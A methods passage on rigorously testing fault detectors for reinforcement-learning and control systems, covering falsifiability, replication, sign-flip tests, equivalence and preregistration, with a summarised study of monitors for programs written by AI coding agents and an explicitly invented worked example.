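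Checking realism after the search is less reliable. Chang and colleagues compared the attacking car with an ordinary driver and concluded that their learned policy behaved more realistically than the sampling method. On the multi-lane highway, the learned policy's average divergence from ordinary driving was 0.009, compared with 0.087 for the sampling method. But the standard deviations across four repetitions were about 0.15 or more, larger than the difference between the two averages.

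Once a designer uses a scenario from the search to retrain the detector or move its threshold, that scenario is no longer held out. Cheng and colleagues kept a separate test set of randomly drawn scenarios for this reason. Searching again with the revised detector is also worthwhile, because fixing one weakness may create another.

Scenarios found by search are also unsuitable for ranking detectors. A search uses the attacked detector's scores at every step, whereas fixed severity tiers can be set without looking at any detector's scores. The search therefore finds scenarios that the attacked detector handles poorly, and another detector will usually look better on them. A fair comparison requires attacking both detectors with the same search ranges and number of simulations, then rerunning the failures with new random seeds to see which recur.

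## Deciding when a detection claim has been refuted

A single missed crash refutes the claim that a detector always gives a timely alarm. Papers more often claim that a new detector works better than an old one, and it is less clear what would refute that. If the new detector does worse on Acrobot, its designer can reply that it was meant for walking robots, or that AUROC is the wrong metric.

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The claim "this detector works better" is not falsifiable until it specifies the detector, the baseline, the metric, the set of environments, the smallest gain that matters and the rule for deciding. For example, a designer might claim that ACTI's AUROC is at least 0.02 higher than PEDM's on average over simulated control tasks, and agree to drop the claim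 if a 95% interval for the gain lies entirely below 0.02.

The smallest gain that matters depends on its practical effect. If scores are Gaussian with equal variance, raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92 increases the share of faulty steps a detector catches at a 5% false-alarm rate from about 57% to 63%. Raising it from 0.900 to 0.902 adds less than one percentage point, which few users would notice.

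A test of a falsifiable claim can still be too easy. Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. A detector tested only on the faults its designer tuned it for would probably pass even if the claim about it were false.

### Checks before blaming the detector

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. If a detector raises no alarm in a test where software was supposed to jam an engine, the detector may be bad, or the software may have failed to jam the engine.

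Popper accepted that anyone can rescue a theory by adding an assumption, but he allowed only additions that make the theory easier to test. Under that rule, a designer can defend a detection claim by saying that the fault had no effect, because a researcher can measure the effect. The designer can say that the environment was unsuitable only if they specified in advance which environments are suitable.

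| Other explanation for a failed test | Check that should pass first |
|---|---|
| The fault had no effect | Faulty rollouts differ from their clean twins by a preset amount, for the policies under test |
| The recordings contain no evidence of the fault | A classifier trained on labeled examples finds it on new seeds |
| The threshold is stale | The false-alarm rate on fresh clean rollouts is close to its target |
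| The fault software is wrong | Zero severity reproduces the clean rollouts |
| The detector's code is wrong | The detector reproduces its earlier gain in the reference environment |
| The baseline's code is wrong | The baseline reproduces a published result |

If one of these checks fails, the test does not count for or against the detector. The threshold check matters only for claims about alarms and delays, and failing it does not void the test if the designer claimed that the old threshold would keep working. If the detector cannot reproduce its earlier gain, the code may be wrong, or the original result may have been a fluke.

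Researchers should run the same checks when the detector performs well, since a bug can raise a score as easily as lower it. If they checked only disappointing results, they would remove failures and keep lucky successes.

### Environments, policies and seeds

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares trained agents to laboratory rats. It shows a large gap between the best and worst of 30 copies of one agent in a simple maze. It also advises caution about dropping outliers, because animal researchers can exclude rats with genes known to impair performance, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a badly performing agent.

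The unit of replication is whatever a researcher must repeat independently to support a claim. It is the rollout for a claim about one policy, the policy for a claim about policies trained in a certain way, and the environment for a claim about new environments.

Suppose each seed produces a newly trained policy and its rollouts. The gain for seed $s$ in environment $e$ is

$$g_{es}=\mu+u_e+v_{es},$$

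where $\mu$ is the average gain over all environments of the kind named in the claim, $u_e$ is the deviation of environment $e$ from that average, and $v_{es}$ is the further deviation of the seed. If $u_e$ has variance $V_e$ and $v_{es}$ has variance $V_s$, the average over $E$ environments with $S$ seeds in each has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar g)=\frac{V_e}{E}+\frac{V_s}{ES}.$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. With both standard deviations at 0.05, the standard errors are:

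| Environments | Seeds in each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.020 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.009 |

A researcher who tests in only one environment cannot detect most of this error. The standard error estimated from 100 seeds is only 0.005, so any gain above about 0.01 looks significant. But if the true average gain over environments were zero, a single environment would still show a gain that large 42% of the time, so the test is not, in Mayo's terms, a severe test of a claim about environments in general.

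### The smallest possible p-value

A sign-flip test checks whether the average gain differs from zero without assuming that gains follow a normal distribution. It does assume that, if neither detector is better, each environment's gain is equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher computes the average gain for every combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

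There are $2^E$ combinations. The observed one always counts, and so does its mirror image with every sign reversed, so a two-sided test has

$$p\ge\frac{2}{2^E}.$$

With five environments, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so even a detector that wins by a wide margin in all five cannot reach the usual 0.05 level. With six, the p-value can be as low as 0.031, but only if all six gains have the same sign.

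Mittag and colleagues used a sign-flip test in their six-environment study, flipping signs by policy. For ACTI's AUROC lead over PEDM, they report p = 0.00003 after Holm's correction, which makes the test stricter when a study makes several comparisons. Flipping signs by environment instead would give p = 0.031, or 0.094 after correction for three comparisons.

The policy-level test is valid for the question it answers, which is whether ACTI would keep its lead with newly trained policies in the same six environments. Its interval and p-value do not cover a seventh environment. The published means give some idea of how much wider such an interval would be:

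| Environment | ACTI's lead over PEDM in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.104 |
| LunarLander | 0.049 |
| Acrobot | 0.047 |
| Ant | 0.021 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.017 |
| Humanoid | 0.007 |

The average gain is 0.041, with a standard deviation of 0.035. Treating the environments as a random sample gives a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.078 for the average gain over similar environments, roughly ten times as wide as the published interval of 0.037 to 0.044. For the gain in a single new environment, the range is −0.057 to 0.139. These estimates are rough because Mittag and colleagues did not choose the environments at random, and because Breakout has a large influence. Without Breakout, the average gain is 0.028.

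Training more policies would barely narrow the wider interval because, judging by the published interval, variation between policies accounts for less than 2% of the variance between the six environment averages. Testing in sixteen environments instead of six would roughly halve the width of the wider interval.

### No difference, equivalence and a gain everywhere

Let $\delta$ be the smallest gain that matters. The result supports the claim if the whole interval for the gain is above $\delta$, refutes it if the whole interval is below $\delta$, and leaves it undecided if the interval contains $\delta$.

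With $\delta=0.02$ as the minimum lead, the results support the claim that ACTI leads PEDM by at least that much in the six environments tested, but they don't settle whether it would in new ones. ACTI's lead over the variant without actions is 0.010 (0.008 to 0.011), which is significantly above zero. But the whole range is below 0.02, so the result refutes a claim of at least that lead in the tested environments, which a significance test alone would not have shown.

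A difference that is not significant does not show that two detectors perform equally well, because a small or noisy study may fail to find a large difference. To show equivalence, a researcher sets a margin in advance and tests two hypotheses, that the first detector is better by more than the margin and that the second is. Rejecting both at the 5% level is equivalent to finding that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

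The difference in detection delay between ACTI and PEDM was −1.4 steps (95% interval −3.5 to 0.7), which is not significant. A user who considers five steps negligible could treat the delays as equivalent in the six environments, but the interval is too wide to establish equivalence within two steps. A researcher who chose the equivalence margin after seeing the interval could therefore reach either conclusion.

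A detector that is better on average also may not be better in every environment. One environment where it reliably does worse refutes the claim that it is better in all environments of that kind, but no finite number of wins proves the claim. ACTI beat PEDM in all six environments tested, yet at the 5% level this does not rule out that PEDM is better in as many as 39% of such environments.

Comparisons that do not rely on a simple average can also require many runs. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, a rigorous benchmark that weights environments adversarially could need 1,000 seeds or more to identify the best algorithm, unless one algorithm dominates in every environment.

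### Registering the rule in advance

A decision rule is much less useful if the researcher can choose it after seeing the scores. In preregistration, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for behavioral experiments on language models. Its main requirements carry over to detector tests:

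- State the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, including any minimum effect.
- Disclose pilot runs and how many versions the researcher tried.
- Fix the rules for excluding data.
- List every planned variation and report all of them.

Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the model, prompt and analysis, the result ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. A detector's designer has similar freedom in choosing window lengths, fault severities and thresholds.

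Vaccaro rejects the objection that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, arguing that low cost makes it more necessary because researchers can easily search for a version that works. It is harder to answer the objection that a researcher can explore first and then register the version that succeeded. Disclosing the pilot history helps only if the researcher is honest, although a dated record makes deception riskier. For detectors, a stronger safeguard would be to have someone else choose the test faults after the designer has frozen the code.

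The template allows plans to change in response to early results if the rules for changing them are also fixed in advance. For example, a detector test could specify that if a fault has less than the required effect in pilot rollouts, the tester will raise the fault's strength to the next level on a list.

### A study with 120 registered predictions

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) registered 120 predictions, most of them about monitors and repairs, and reported every outcome. They studied programs that AI coding agents had written and improved through repeated trials. The programs played the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo and the survival game Craftax, adjusted the number of servers in a simulated online service (autoscaling), and compiled daily reports in AppWorld, a suite of simulated applications. Because these controllers are written programs, the study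 provides only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Each program was frozen and its environment changed, for example by making divers in Seaquest swim away from the submarine. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original score over ten episodes. A monitor counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

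The programs' own checks, which the agents wrote, competed with three outside monitors. The outcome rule raised an alarm when an episode had less than half the usual number of successes. The general monitor learned the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 unchanged episodes. The third was a monitor that the same model wrote on request after it had finished improving the program. In Seaquest, the requested monitors missed 25% of failures and raised alarms on 8% of the changed programs that still worked. The table compares the programs' own checks with the other two monitors, for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

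| | Seaquest | Kangaroo | Autoscaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures tested | 168 | 22 | 25 |
| Missed by the program's own checks | 52% | 55% | 64% |
| Missed by the outcome rule | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Missed by the general monitor | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| General monitor's alarms on changed programs that still worked | 69% | 58% | 52% |

The general monitor caught most failures but also reacted to harmless changes. The outcome rule raised alarms on at most 11% of the changed programs that still worked. It needs a success signal that the program can read while running, which AppWorld does not provide.

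A few changes caused most of the 168 Seaquest failures, so the failures are not independent tests. Treating them as independent would give the 52% miss rate a 95% interval of about 44% to 60%, but Cao and colleagues resampled both programs and environment changes and got 32% to 71%. Of all 120 predictions, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 were undetermined, and one held for four of the five models it covered. Many predictions repeat the same test with another model or task, so these totals are not a success rate for a single theory.

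As an example of how the rules worked, the general monitor was predicted to miss at most 10% of failures, and significantly fewer than the programs' own checks missed.

| Test | Failures missed | Difference from own checks, percentage points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, round 1 | 21 of 50 | Not needed | Failed |
| Round 2, monitor revised | 13 of 64 | Not needed | Failed |
| Round 3, revised again | Only 11 failures occurred | Not needed | Undetermined |
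| Round 4, revised again | 4 of 76 | −13 (−36 to 10) | Failed |
| Round 5, same monitor | 1 of 20 | −11 (−30 to 0) | Failed |
| Round 6, same monitor | 1 of 70 | −63 (−83 to −44) | Held |
| Round 7, same monitor | 3 of 129 | −52 (−66 to −39) | Held |
| Kangaroo | 4 of 34 | −36 (−47 to −29) | Failed |
| Autoscaling | 0 of 46 | −64 (−79 to −44) | Held |

After each revision, Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on new environment changes, since the old ones had influenced its design. In rounds 4 and 5 the monitor missed few failures, but its advantage over the programs' own checks was not significant, so the prediction failed. In round 6 the comparison widened from one program format to two, so the later successes did not come from the same test as the earlier failures.

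The Kangaroo verdict depended on one failure, because missing three of 34 instead of four would have met the 10% limit. The rule compared the observed rate with the limit without accounting for the uncertainty in that rate. Under a rule based on an uncertainty interval, the prediction would have been undetermined. The Craftax result was much clearer, because Cao and colleagues predicted false alarms on at most 5% of unchanged days and the general monitor raised them on 68%.

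Two other failed predictions changed the study's conclusion. Cao and colleagues told Codex that only its checks could call it back to repair a program. They expected the new checks to still miss at least 30% of Seaquest failures and half of AppWorld failures, but the checks missed 6% and 0%. The earlier misses therefore did not mean that Codex could not write good checks.

The prediction was that Codex would write better monitors after seeing examples of failure, reducing misses by at least ten percentage points. In three of the 40 sessions, the tool server failed to start. This raised Duhem's problem, because a missed target could reflect a fault in the test setup rather than in the hypothesis. The registered rule counted a session that left no monitor as never raising an alarm, which gave an improvement of four points. Rerunning the three sessions raised that to nine points. The prediction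 failed either way, but if the target had been five points, the result would have depended on how those three sessions were counted.

In AppWorld, both registered definitions of failure produced too few cases. Cao and colleagues chose a third definition after seeing those results, then registered it and tested it on 16 new programs. The programs' own checks missed 95% of 112 failures, so the prediction that they would miss at least half held. The registrations are dated files in the project's own repository, with digital fingerprints in the run logs. Vaccaro recommends a public registry, which would give outsiders stronger proof of the dates.

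### A worked test plan

Ripple is an imaginary detector that checks whether the prediction errors of different sensors rise together. In LunarLander, its designers measured an AUROC 0.050 higher than PEDM's. They now claim Ripple works better than PEDM in general, and they register this plan before testing that claim.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Average claim | Over simulated control tasks, Ripple's AUROC is on average at least 0.02 higher than PEDM's |
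| No-loss claim | Ripple is not worse than PEDM in any environment tested |
| Detector | Ripple 1.0, refitted on clean rollouts in each environment, with no other changes |
| Baseline | PEDM's original code, with the same smoothing and calibration as Ripple |
| Metric | AUROC against clean twins at the same timesteps |
| Environments | Cart and pole, Reacher, Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Pusher, Pendulum and Mountain Car, none of which influenced Ripple's design |
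| Replication | Ten policies per environment, with 20 rollouts for each policy and fault |
| Faults | A stuck actuator, a weak motor, delayed readings and correlated sensor noise, all applied while the policy runs, at strengths set without detector scores |
| Rule for the average claim | Compute a 95% interval from the eight environment averages. Above 0.02 supports the claim, below 0.02 refutes it, and anything else is undecided |
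| Rule for the no-loss claim | A 99.4% interval over policies that lies below zero in any environment refutes it |
| Checks | Every check in the earlier table of alternative explanations except the threshold check |
| If a check fails | Fix software errors and rerun both detectors. Drop a fault without enough effect for both detectors before scoring. With fewer than six usable environments, the verdict is undecided |
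| Lost runs | Rerun once with the same seed. After a second crash, the detector that crashed gets 0.5 |
| Pilot history | Three window lengths and two error measures, tried in LunarLander, Acrobot and HalfCheetah |

The 99.4% intervals are stricter because there are eight chances to find a loss. In the pilots, Ripple's gain had a standard deviation of about 0.015 between environments, so the designers expect the interval for the average claim to extend about 0.013 on each side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to refute the claim if the true gain is near zero, and to support it if the gain is near 0.05.

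The following results are invented. The testers reproduce Ripple's LunarLander gain, at 0.048. Delayed readings have too little effect in Pendulum, so the testers drop that fault there before scoring either detector. All other checks pass.

| Environment | Ripple's gain (invented) | 99.4% interval over policies (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.021 | 0.009 to 0.033 |
| Cart and pole | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.025 |
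| Pusher | 0.009 | −0.004 to 0.022 |
| Reacher | 0.006 | −0.006 to 0.018 |
| Pendulum | 0.002 | −0.009 to 0.013 |
| Walker | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.011 |
| Hopper | −0.012 | −0.027 to 0.003 |
| Mountain Car | −0.021 | −0.034 to −0.008 |

The average gain is 0.002, with a 95% interval of −0.009 to 0.013. The whole interval is below 0.02, which refutes the average claim, and the loss on Mountain Car refutes the no-loss claim. Testing on Swimmer alone would have shown a significant gain.

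Ripple's designers may suggest that it suits machines that move smoothly, because it won in Swimmer and on the cart and pole. They would need to define "smoothly" and test the new claim in other environments, because they would have drawn it from these eight results.
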